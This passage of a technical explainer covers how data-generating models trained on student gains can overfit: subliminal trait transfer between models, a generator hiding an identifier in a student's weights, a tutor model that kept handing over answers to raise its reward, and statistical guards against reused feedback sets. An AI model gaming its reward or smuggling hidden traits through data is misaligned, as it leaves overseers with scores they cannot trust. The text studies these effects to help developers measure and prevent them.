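A skill can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a source model that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model improved at counting letters after training on those answers, while a control trained on the base model's own answers stayed at 26.6%. A Nemotron student, from a different family, reached 9.5%, and its control reached 9.3%. If letter counting had been the feedback task, the answers would have earned a reward with the related student and almost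 none with the Nemotron student.

Experiments with number sequences show a similar gap between model families, though its size varies. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named it in a few percent, up from 0 in 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models for three animals.

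In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined which parts of a shared starting point matter. They used versions of Pythia, a family of small open models, that differed in initial random weights, the order of pretraining data, or both. They counted the runs in which the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. For those runs, they then measured how much stronger the preference was than a matched control's.

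| Source model and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start therefore helps greatly but isn't strictly required. Even when both properties differed, the largest increase was 61.1 points. However, the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at modelling language.

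Tang and colleagues also found that simple properties of the data can transmit the preference. They replaced the source model's numbers with random draws that matched only how often it used each number at the start of a list. These draws preserved 40% to 92% of the effect between identical models in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so the order and context of the numbers seem to matter more in OLMo.

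Nief and colleagues found that transfer also depended on how many parameters LoRA added, and that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they trained every weight, but their model had 160 million parameters, while Nief and colleagues worked mainly with models of 4 and 7 billion.

Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect can depend on the prompt. They trained one student with Qwen's default system prompt. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% under an empty one. The rate before training was 8.9%. A developer who measures gains with the same prompt used in training could mistake such an effect for a general improvement.

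Most data generators write prose or exercises, and the experiments with numbers may understate how far hidden effects can spread through such text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between model families through natural language. Testing the data on a fresh student from another family is a good way to check whether a gain is general, but it doesn't guarantee that the data is free of hidden effects.

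### Distilled images on new architectures

Dataset distillation provides more direct measurements, because researchers routinely test images made with one network on others. *Generative Dataset Distillation* (2024) lists results for CIFAR-10 with ten images per class. The two methods in the table, DSA and the trajectory matching of Cazenavette and colleagues, both used a small convolutional network to make their images.

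| Network trained on the images | DSA | Trajectory matching | Lead of trajectory matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 52.1% | 64.3% | 12.2 points |
| VGG11 | 43.2% | 50.3% | 7.1 points |
| ResNet18 | 42.8% | 46.4% | 3.6 points |
| AlexNet | 35.9% | 34.2% | −1.7 points |

The last column is more informative than the raw drops, since AlexNet might do badly with any 100 images. Trajectory matching has a large advantage on the kind of network used to make the images, loses most of it on ResNet18 and has none on AlexNet. Much of its advantage was therefore specific to the original network.

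Some reported drops in accuracy look worse than they are. *Boosting the Cross-Architecture Generalization of Dataset Distillation through an Empirical Study* (2023) contrasts ResNet18's 53.0% accuracy on one distilled set with its 93.69% on the full dataset, but most of that gap could come from having only ten images per class. Better evidence of overfitting is that ResNet18 usually did better when its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, were the same type as those in the network that made the images.

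*Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) gives another reason for caution. Vision transformers learn poorly from small datasets in general, so a transformer's low score may have little to do with the method used to make the images.

Changing how the new network trains can recover part of the lost accuracy. In *Towards Mitigating Architecture Overfitting on Distilled Datasets* (2023), a distilled set with one image per class gave 44.3% accuracy on the type of network it was made for, 34.4% on ResNet18 and 25.9% on ResNet50. Modified training raised ResNet18 to 45.5%, but ResNet50 only to 33.8%.

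How well the data transfers between architectures also depends on the distillation method. *Exploiting Inter-sample and Inter-feature Relations in Dataset Distillation* (2024) reports accuracies between 67.3% and 69.0% on the same four types of network as in the table, so overfitting to an architecture is avoidable, at least on this benchmark. However, *DIVER* (2026) still describes weak transfer as a critical limitation of existing methods.

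### A student that never starts again

Data can also depend on the scoring student's history. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) compared students that restart before every round with students that keep training between rounds in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*. In one experiment, the student was a linear classifier that had to learn to recognise MNIST digits from a single synthetic image. Each round adjusted the image and its label, a set of scores for the ten digits, to lower the student's loss on 10,000 real digits.

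| Student | Accuracy with one synthetic image | Accuracy with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing student | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| New student trained on the final version of the data | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| Student restarted every round | 30.7% | 89.1% |

The continuing student learned almost everything from an image that changed every round. It had therefore trained on hundreds of different images, and its weights retained something from each. A new student trained on only one version of the image scored barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Vicol and colleagues found the same pattern with pictures of clothing and with CIFAR-10.

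In one example, two classes of points were arranged in concentric rings, and the method could adjust only two synthetic points, one for each class. Over thousands of rounds, these points moved along the boundary between the rings, and the student that kept training throughout learned the whole boundary. No single pair of positions was enough to teach it to a new student.

The same thing can happen with a text generator. Suppose its first batch of exercises corrects a student's sign errors, for a gain of 4 points, and its second corrects the student's misreading of percentages, for a gain of 3. The continuing student has gained 7 points, but a fresh student trained only on the second batch gains 3. Both batches are sound, but the developer would be wrong to credit the final batch, or the final generator, with the whole improvement.

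A developer who uses a continuing student should therefore save every batch the student trains on and test the whole sequence on a fresh student. SOAR does part of this by saving the batch that led to each promotion.

### Generators whose data did transfer

Such and colleagues gave their generative teaching networks a new random student in every round to keep the generator from overfitting to one student. For CIFAR-10, these students were small networks with five convolutional layers, and the finished generator's images were unrecognisable. The more complex designs in the architecture search still learned from the images, although none of them had been used to train the generator. Such and colleagues found that training the generator on those designs directly was prohibitively slow.

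They also checked whether the generator led every student to the same solution. They trained 32 networks on separate batches from one generator and averaged their predictions. The averaged predictions were more accurate than those of a typical single network, even with an architecture that was not used to train the generator. Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes, so the networks had not all learned the same function.

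The appearance of data is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps only the student that scored it. Unfamiliar networks learned from unrecognisable images, while training on readable paraphrases encoded a picture in one network's weights.

In Montessori-Instruct, Li and colleagues trained a generator on the measured gains of a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, then used its data to train Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. All four did better with this data than with the untuned generator's. Three of them come from families that had no part in the scoring, and all are at least six times the size of the student that did the scoring, so the generator must have learned something general about writing useful instructions. But Li and colleagues don't compare it on these models with a generator trained on a larger student's gains, so some of its skill may still be specific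 to the small student.

Two differences may explain why this data transferred so well when the QR code probably would not. Li and colleagues measured loss on a broad collection of instructions, which any student can lower by getting better at following instructions, whereas the code was defined by positions in GPT-2's weights. They also optimised far less, using scores for about 10,000 examples in their first round, while the QR code experiment used nearly 20 million (200 updates of 98,304 paraphrases). With enough training, a generator with a useful target could still begin to exploit one student's peculiarities.

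### Resetting, varying and pooling students

Resetting the student before every round prevents the problem that Vicol and colleagues found, because each score then reflects only the current data. But it takes more computing when each student trains to completion, and it limits the generator to teaching students at the start of training. Resetting to the same weights every time also doesn't prevent overfitting to those weights. Thrush and colleagues reset GPT-2 before each round, which gave the generator a fixed target to learn.

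Varying the student makes any one student's peculiarities less useful to the generator. Drawing new random weights for a small network takes almost no extra computing, but varying the student makes the generator's task harder, as Wang and colleagues found with dataset distillation.

Language models are harder to vary because a developer can't pretrain a new one for every round. The practical choice is to use a few existing models from different families. Two versions of the same model would add little variety, since they share most of their training.

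If the student changes from round to round, the reward should be based only on comparisons between batches that trained the same student. The same applies when one student keeps improving.

Pooling means training several different students on each batch and combining their gains. Training three students of similar size takes about three times as much computing as training one. But SOAR already trains four copies of one student on each batch to reduce noise, and a developer could replace them with four different models of similar size for roughly the same amount of computing. The same four models would train on every batch, so a model that always gains more than the others would not give any batch an advantage.

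The reward also depends on how the students' gains are combined. A batch that raises one student's score by 12 points and leaves two others unchanged has an average gain of 4 points, the same as a batch that raises all three by 4. Rewarding the smallest gain would give these batches 0 and 4. This favours data that helps every student, but it penalises exercises that suit only some students and lets one unlucky training run determine the reward. The median also gives 0 and 4 here and is less sensitive to a single bad run.

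Using a smaller student also saves computing. Li and colleagues suggest measuring gains with a small model and using the trained generator to write data for larger ones, as they did with the 1.1-billion-parameter student. This works only if the small model can make measurable progress on the feedback problems. If it fails all of them before and after training, the accuracy gain is zero for every batch, and the generator has nothing to learn from.

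## Generators that fit the feedback set

Testing a fresh student can show that the data suits only one model, but not if the developer uses the feedback set for the test. By then, the generator may have learned a lot about the problems in that set, even if it never had direct access to them.

Suppose one of 60 feedback problems has the answer 24, and the student can't solve it. In one round, a batch happens to contain several exercises with the answer 24, and the student trained on it guesses 24 on the feedback problem. Its score rises by 1.7 points, and the update makes the generator slightly more likely to write exercises with that answer. A single coincidence is hard to tell from the other noise in a round. But the problem and its answer never change, so the generator is rewarded every time the coincidence recurs, and after enough rounds its parameters hold a fact about the feedback set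 that it was never shown. The generator of Thrush and colleagues learned a 32-character identifier this way, from only the student's loss.

### How the error grows with reuse

Imagine first that the developer writes k batches before seeing any score, trains a student on each, and tests all the students on the same n problems. The problems are a random sample of the subject, so each student's measured accuracy differs somewhat from its true accuracy over the whole subject. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the probability that any of the k errors exceeds ε:

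$$\Pr[\text{some error}>\varepsilon]\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

so the largest error grows roughly as √(ln k / n).

| Batches written in advance | Largest error, n = 64 | Largest error, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 16 | 22.5 points | 5.7 points |
| 800 | 28.5 points | 7.2 points |

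These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. Increasing the number of batches from one to 800 less than doubles the limit, while increasing the number of problems from 64 to 1,000 divides it by four. If the batches really were fixed in advance, a developer with 1,000 problems could test hundreds of batches fairly safely.

Each batch a generator produces depends on the scores of earlier batches. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how much this can matter. Suppose the feedback set is a true/false test, and an attacker who knows nothing about the subject fills in 800 answer sheets at random and sees only each sheet's total score. (A 200-round run of SOAR also produces 800 batch rewards.) The attacker keeps every sheet with at least half the answers correct, then answers each question with the majority vote of those sheets.

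| Answers submitted | Expected score, n = 64 | Expected score, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The best of the 800 random sheets | 70% | 55% |
| The majority vote | 97% | 69% |
| Either one, on new questions | 50% | 50% |

Every sheet that scores above half agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The attacker's advantage therefore grows as √(k/n) instead of √(ln k / n). According to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the usual guarantee for a held-out set becomes worthless once the number of adaptive tests reaches the number of problems. With 64 problems and four batches a round, that takes 16 rounds.

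A policy gradient is uncomfortably similar to this attack, since it also adds together whatever scored above average. The main difference is that a generator can influence the student's answers only by changing the student's training data, and the effect on the answers is noisy.

### Guarding a set that has to be reused

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, devised a way to reuse held-out data safely by revealing less about it. Their method, Thresholdout, uses a training set that the analyst can study freely and a holdout set that only the program can see. When the analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a model's accuracy, the program proceeds as follows:

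1. It computes the average on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 with some random noise added, it returns the average from the training set. The analyst learns only that the two sets agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted results grows more slowly than the square of that size.

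Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They then chose 500 variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout set. With Thresholdout, the accuracy estimate stayed within about 0.04 of the true accuracy.

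A developer could use the same idea for a generator by splitting the feedback problems into an expendable set and a guarded one, but would lose the mathematical guarantee. With the theorem's constants, keeping 800 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence would take about 6.8 million guarded problems, even if the program had to stop at the first overfitted result. The method still worked in Dwork and colleagues' own experiment, which used looser settings than the proof requires.

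The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, is simpler. It reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the competitor can't tell a slightly better submission from a much worse one. Even if competitors adapt freely to the scores they see, the error in the best reported score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)<sup>1/3</sup>. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can do better than √(ln k / n).

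One version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between two submissions. Suppose a new student and the previous best differ on 10 of 64 problems, each solving some that the other missed. The new student's score would count only if it solved at least seven of those ten. When Blum and Hardt tried the voting attack on 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's scores hardly changed. They then reran a real competition from the website Kaggle, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's.

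The Ladder would make a poor reward for a generator. Most batches don't beat the best score so far, so in nearly every round all the batches would get the same reward, and there would be no differences for the policy gradient to use. The Ladder is better suited to the developer's occasional yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to promote a student or replace the saved version of the generator.

### Why image benchmarks survived

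Researchers have reused some benchmarks for years with less harm than this theory allows. Recht and colleagues collected new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 using the original procedures, then tested existing models on them. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), accuracy generally fell on the new images, but little or none of the drop came from researchers adapting to the old test sets. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that they found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

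*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) conflicts with the later survey of a hundred Kaggle competitions. It cites Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reusing test sets leads to overfitting, and reports that comparisons with fresh test sets frequently show this. It relies on particular contests and forum discussions, so the survey is the better guide to what usually happens.

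How far this carries over to a generator depends on why the benchmarks held up, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

Overfitting is limited partly because competing models make similar mistakes. If two models fail on almost the same images, luck can't separate their scores by much, so a thousand such models give fewer chances to overfit than a thousand unrelated ones. This should help with generators too, because the students in one round start as identical copies and train only briefly, so most of their answers stay the same.

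Another explanation is the number of possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that attacks like the majority vote get weaker as the number of classes grows. A random guess is right half the time on a true/false question but almost never on a competition problem, so scoring guesses on competition problems reveals little about the answers. This protects a feedback set of mathematics problems with free-form answers when the reward is based on accuracy, but not when it is based on loss, because the loss falls whenever the student gives the right answer slightly more probability, even if it would still answer wrongly.

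The remaining explanations concern how people behave, but a generator behaves differently. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often check only whether a new model beats the old one, which amounts to running the Ladder by hand. A policy gradient uses every score, including the bad ones. Zrnic and Hardt considered analysts who can't make arbitrary use of results from long ago, but a generator's parameters carry the effects of every past reward. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* relates overfitting by AI agents that do machine learning research to how far their work can be compressed. Dwork and colleagues had already proved a version of this idea. If everything the analyst has learned from the holdout set fits into b bits, the probability of being misled rises by at most a factor of 2<sup>b</sup>. With 1,000 problems and an allowed error of 10 points, that leaves room for about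 23 bits, or two full scores. A research agent might pass on its findings in a short note, but a generator stores what it has learned as changes to billions of parameters.

The difference in size is just as important. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, and researchers had reported hundreds of results on it. For 500 models fixed in advance, the formula above limits the largest error to about 1 point. SOAR drew its rewards for the MATH experiments from 359 problems, where the limit for 800 batches is 12 points. The benchmark studies are a reason not to expect the worst case, but they are weak evidence that a score based on a few hundred problems stays accurate when a model is trained directly on it.

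### Topics, format and answers

A generator can fit a feedback set to three degrees, and they do unequal harm.

The generator can match the feedback set's topics. This is desirable if those topics represent what the developer wants the student to learn, since the feedback set is meant to steer the generator towards them. It is a problem if chance skews the set's mix of topics. Suppose 12 of the 60 feedback problems involve circles, but circles make up only 5% of the subject. Data that raises the student's accuracy on circle problems by 40 points then adds 8 points to its feedback score but only 2 to its accuracy over the whole subject.

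The generator can also match the feedback set's format and quirks. If every feedback answer is a positive whole number, exercises with whole-number answers will teach the student to round off, or to prefer the one whole number among its guesses. This improves the student's score only on exams with the same convention. Testing the student on new problems from the same source won't reveal this, because they share the convention.

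At worst, the generator can supply the answers to the feedback set. A student might learn to answer 24 whenever a problem resembles a feedback problem whose answer is 24, but it would have learned nothing it can use elsewhere. Testing the student on new problems from the same source, or on the old problems with different numbers, exposes this.

### The tutor that kept giving the answer

There is little published evidence that language-model generators supply answers to their feedback sets. A close case comes from the tutoring system EDUARDO, which Macina and colleagues trained on the measured gains of a frozen student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An earlier system, TutorRL, tested its student on the problem the student had just discussed, with the whole conversation still visible. Stating the answer was the easiest way to raise the reward, so TutorRL's designers had to add and tune a penalty.

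Macina and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by testing the student on a variant of the problem, with the tutor's words hidden. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each problem with different numbers or a different story, producing 8,671 pairs. The tutor also receives a penalty if another model judges that it said something false or gave away the solution.

The table compares 4-billion-parameter versions of the tutor. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's reply in real conversations.

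| Training | Solutions handed over | Gain on the discussed problem | Gain on the variant | Preferred to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31% | 0.37 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Without the two rules | 61% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 65% |
| Rewarded on the discussed problem | 47% | 0.40 | 0.23 | 56% |

Handing over the solution no longer earned the tutor any reward, but only the rules discouraged it. They halved how often it happened but didn't eliminate it. One possible reason is that Qwen3.6-27B enforced the rules in training, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have been stricter, judged the final conversations. A larger tutor, with 27 billion parameters, handed over solutions in 9% of conversations, the same rate as before training.

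The comparison used one random seed and one saved version of each tutor, so the differences of 0.02 or 0.03 in gain mean little. The differences in behaviour are much larger. All three tutors score about the same on the reward used to train them, so a developer who watched only that reward would have had no reason to prefer the first.

A tutor in conversation can fit the feedback set more easily than a data generator that never sees the feedback problems. The tutor reads the problem, can often solve it, and speaks directly to a student whose parameters never change. The generator would have to work out the answers from scores, which is far slower. If the developer puts the problems in the generator's prompt, though, the generator is in much the same position as the tutor.

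The result also shows a limit of rewriting the feedback problems. Changing the numbers every round would remove the generator's reward for supplying old answers. But it would not make the generator stop writing exercises that have become useless if they don't lower its reward, and those exercises would still take up space in the student's training data.

### Choosing and protecting the feedback set

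The best protection against a generator fitting the feedback set is a larger set, since errors shrink with the square root of its size, but hard problems with checked answers are scarce. Sundaram and colleagues could use only half of theirs for training and feedback, because their student models solved so few test problems that progress on a smaller test set would have been indistinguishable from chance.

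SOAR scores each round's batches on 64 problems drawn afresh from the training half. This reduces the reward a generator can get by learning to supply the answer to one problem. With a fixed set of 64, that answer would add 1.6 percentage points to the reward every round. With 64 drawn from 359, the problem appears in about 18% of rounds, so the average gain falls to 0.3 points. But over 200 rounds, each of the 359 MATH problems still comes up about 36 times, and each of the 714 HARP problems about 18 times. Using every problem only once would require 12,800 problems.

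**Prompts.** Leaving the feedback problems out of the generator's prompt prevents it from copying them directly, as generators tend to do even with ordinary seed examples. It also withholds useful information. *DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) is a set of environments where a generator, GPT-4o, is shown a student's mistakes and writes training data to correct them. GPT-4o's parameters never change, so its only information about the student comes from the prompt. The table shows student accuracy when GPT-4o wrote data freely after seeing either the student's errors or random training examples.

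| Task and student | Before | With random examples | With the student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (PaliGemma 3B) | 44.2% | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics (Gemma 2 2B) | 15.8% | 19.8% | 23.4% |
| Programming (Llama 3 8B) | 16.5% | 16.5% | 18.9% |

Showing the generator the errors added about 3.5 points on average, and without them the data didn't help on two of the three tasks. A developer who wants this benefit can show the generator mistakes from one set of problems and compute its rewards on another. Copying a problem from the first set then earns a reward only if it also helps on the second.

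**A second set for choosing checkpoints.** The generator at round 150 may write better data than the one at round 200. Choosing between them by their feedback scores favours whichever fits the feedback set more closely, so the developer needs a second set of problems that were never used to compute rewards. The highest score on this second set also tends to overstate the student's accuracy, because it was selected for being high. Suppose a developer compares 20 versions on 180 problems, and each version's student has a true accuracy of 10%. If the scores were independent, the highest would be about 4 points too high. Successive versions resemble one another, so the actual overestimate would be smaller.

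Sundaram and colleagues tried separate validation sets and cross-validation, but found both extremely noisy because there were so few problems. They tuned SOAR's learning rate, batch size and promotion threshold on the same training half that supplied the rewards. They stopped training a fresh student on MATH or HARP when its training reward levelled off, at the first point where the slope of the reward curve fell below 15% of its steepest value. This stopping rule is worth copying for small datasets because it uses no held-out problems, which leaves them for the final test.

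*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines how often, in ordinary machine learning, a setting chosen for its validation score does worse on new data than one the search had already found. This did not happen in about 60% of searches. Repeated cross-validation, which rotates the validation examples many times, reduced the problem considerably compared with a single split. Rotating the feedback set in the same way would require retraining the generator for each rotation, which few developers could do because one SOAR run takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

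**Near-duplicates.** The developer can search the generated data for feedback problems. Montessori-Instruct discarded instructions as too similar when their ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, exceeded 0.7. The same check would work between exercises and feedback problems. It would catch copies and light rewording, but miss a problem retold with another story. It also wouldn't detect that 24 had become an unusually common answer, but counting the answers would, with very little computation. Some overlap is harmless, since a good exercise on a standard method will often resemble a test problem that needs it.

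**Fewer and coarser rewards.** Kaggle limits how often competitors can submit and, to some extent, the precision of their scores. A developer can likewise run fewer rounds or give the generator only the ranking of its batches. With 64 feedback problems, the scores of four batches carry up to 24 bits of information, while their ranking carries less than 5. Over 200 rounds, the rankings still total more than 900 bits, far more than the 23 that the guarantee allows for 1,000 problems. Most of those bits are noise from the students' training, which hides the feedback set roughly as Thresholdout's added noise does. Averaging over more copies of the student reduces this noise, which makes the reward more accurate but also reveals more about the set.

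These measures slow the fitting, but none of them restores a useful guarantee at the sizes developers work with. Developers still have to measure how much fitting has occurred.

### Few measurements of the gap

The obvious way to test whether a generator has fit the feedback set is to compare the student's gain on that set with its gain on unused problems, scored the same way. Few papers on language-model generators report this comparison, even among those from 2025 and 2026.

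Khan and colleagues use validation accuracy to choose which round of data to keep. Their main results don't compare the gain on the validation problems with the gain on the test problems, so the amount of overfitting from that choice is unknown. Some of their generators work from a list of skills to teach, and in one experiment they drew up the list for mathematics from the test problems. The student reached 19.5%, compared with 18.25% when the list came from the usual source. The 18.25% is doubtful, because the main results give 19.5% for what appears to be the same setup and 18.25% for programming. If the main results are right, drawing the list from the test problems added nothing, rather than the point or so that the experiment suggests.

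Sundaram and colleagues report detailed results for the test half of their problems but no matching gains for the training half, so only a rough comparison is possible. SOAR promotes a student only when the recent rewards average more than one percentage point, so a student promoted at least twice should have gained roughly 2 points or more on the feedback problems. On the test problems, promoted students' single-attempt success rate rose from 0.3% to 1.0% on MATH and from 0.2% to 0.6% on HARP. These gains are much smaller, probably in part because the rewards used the student's most probable answer while the tests used random samples, which tend to be less accurate. Lucky rounds would also have triggered some of the promotions, so the 2-point estimate may be too high. Over 32 attempts, the same students improved from 7.5% to 18.1% on MATH and from 6.4% to 11.8% on HARP, so a substantial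 part of what they learned carried over to new problems.

EDUARDO's figures come closest to a matched pair because they give the same student's gains on the discussed problem and its variant. With the tutor rewarded on the discussed problem, the student gained 0.40 on that problem and 0.23 on the variant, a difference of 0.17. The difference was 0.12 with the tutor rewarded on the variant, and 0.20 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not trained on either. Most of the gap therefore does not come from the reward.

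*CompassPlay* offers some evidence against this, because its lead over the difficulty reward was no larger on MATH500, the benchmark closest to its feedback problems, than on average across the five mathematics benchmarks. But the feedback set had only 32 problems, and comparing benchmarks can't show whether the model improved more on those problems than on the rest of MATH.

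## Testing a trained generator before using its data

Training measures how much the generator's data helps the scoring student on the feedback set. Some of that gain may be specific to that student or to those problems. Testing both the scoring student and a different student on the feedback set and on a new set of problems shows how much of the gain carries over.

### Two students, two test sets

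Before the generator's training begins, the developer splits the available problems at random into a feedback set and an untouched test set. The developer also sets aside a fresh student from another model family that starts at about the same level. The finished generator then writes a new dataset, both students train on it from their starting weights, and both take both tests. Suppose they gain the following:

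| | Feedback set | Untouched test set |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring student | +12 points | +7 points |
| Fresh student | +8 points | +4 points |

The scoring student gains 12 points on the feedback problems. The fresh student gains 4 points on the untouched problems, so 4 of the 12 depend on neither the feedback set nor the scoring student. The fresh student gains 8 points on the feedback problems, so another 4 are specific to the feedback set. The scoring student gains 7 points on the untouched problems, so 3 are specific to that student. The remaining point appears only when the scoring student takes the feedback test.

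Anyone else who uses the data will train some other student, and will want it to solve problems that had no part in the rewards. Only the bottom-right figure comes from such a case. The best estimate for a user is therefore 4 points, a third of what the reward suggested. (A developer who only ever wants to train the scoring student could expect about 7.)

This subtraction assumes that the two sets are equally easy to improve on and that the two students learn equally well from ordinary data. Training both students on the untrained generator's data tests both assumptions. Suppose this data adds 5 and 4 points for the scoring student and 4 and 3 for the fresh one. Subtracting those gains leaves 7 and 3 in the top row, and 4 and 1 in the bottom row. In this example, training the generator added 7 points by the measure used to train it and 1 point for a user.

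Published tests rarely fill in all four cells. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) varied only the scoring student in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*. Their generator rewrites a stronger model's worked solutions, and its proxy reward is higher when the wording is predictable to the scoring student and the solution contains no abandoned attempts. They trained three versions of the generator, each with a different scoring student, and used each one to teach Llama-3.2-3B. That model averaged 31.5% on six mathematics benchmarks after learning from the original solutions. With rewritten solutions, it averaged 33.9% when it was also the scoring student, 33.0% when the scoring student was Qwen2.5-7B, and 32.3% when it was Llama-3.2-1B. Changing the scoring student therefore reduced the gain from 2.4 points to 1.5 and 0.8 points respectively. But repeated runs with a different student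 varied by about 0.65 points, so the smaller reduction could easily be due to chance.

### Controls

A gain in the bottom-right cell can still have explanations that have nothing to do with the reward.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same amount of data from the untrained generator | The original model could already write useful exercises |
| The same computing time spent on training the student directly | More training of any kind would have helped as much |
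| The same amount of real data | Existing problems would have done the job |
| A generator trained on a proxy reward | A reward that takes less computing would have worked as well |
| The same exercises with random marks | The student improves on almost anything |

The developer should give the untrained generator the best prompt they can write, because rewording SEAL's prompt helped at least as much as training did. The untrained generator's output should also go through the same filters as the trained generator's. Each filter should be tested against a random selection of the same size, because it may add little. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason in Greek on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning scored 69.5%, compared with 69.0% when trained on 15,607 random examples. The predicted difference was more than 2 points.

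The compute budget for direct training should include every student run used to calculate the rewards. SOAR's comparison did not meet this standard. The comparison with a proxy reward also needs equal compute, since *CompassPlay*'s reward overtook a difficulty reward only after long training.

### How many seeds

Suppose the trained generator's data beats the untrained generator's by 2 points. Two students trained on the same data with different random seeds can differ by more than that. The usual formula for the number of runs needed with each kind of data is

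$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here Δ is the difference to detect, and σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Verma (2026) puts σ at about 5 points in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models. With Δ = 2, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 25 / 4 = 98.1, which rounds up to 99 runs with each kind of data.

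| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs with each kind of data to detect 2 points |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 |
| 2 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 36 |
| 5 points | 99 |

The smallest counts should go up by one or two, because the formula treats σ as known and in practice it isn't. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents try to improve a small model, most standard deviations across three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9. Three identical runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the required number of runs could range from 21 to about 3,000. Using a figure from another project is no more reliable. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, the number of seeds needed to detect one difference fell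 from five to one between two settings of the same experiment.

Pairing the runs can greatly reduce the number needed. The developer trains on both kinds of data with the same seeds and measures the difference within each pair. This helps only when runs that share a seed tend to score high or low together. The number of pairs needed is 7.85 σ<sub>d</sub>²/Δ², where σ<sub>d</sub> is the standard deviation of the differences, so about eight pairs are needed when σ<sub>d</sub> and Δ are both 2 points. Luo and colleagues found that each method's mathematics score varied by about 0.65 points between seeds, but the gain within a pair varied by only 0.22. *DISCOVER* (2026), a method for choosing training data for models that handle images and text, beat a random choice of the same size by an average of 3.25 points over three pairs, with a 95% interval of 2.12 to 4.37.

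Agreement among a few seeds is weaker evidence than it looks. All three seeds of *Ask-E* (2026), which trains a model to write questions, beat the baseline by 0.7 to 1.4 points on 550 problems. If there were no effect, three independent differences would still all be positive one time in eight.

The developer also has to decide whether to repeat only the student's training or the generator's as well. Training 99 students on one generator's data can show that this generator's data is good, which is all a user needs to know. Showing that the reward reliably produces good generators requires training the generator many times. At SOAR's minimum of roughly 1,500 GPU-hours a run, 99 generators would take about 150,000 GPU-hours. In either case, each student should train on a newly generated sample so that one lucky dataset can't decide the result.

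More seeds don't make up for a small test, since every run is tested on the same problems. If two students get different results on a tenth of the problems, detecting a 2-point difference between them takes about 2,000 problems (7.85 × 0.10 / 0.02²). Few collections of hard problems are that large, so a developer with 200 problems should aim to detect a larger difference.

### Reading the data

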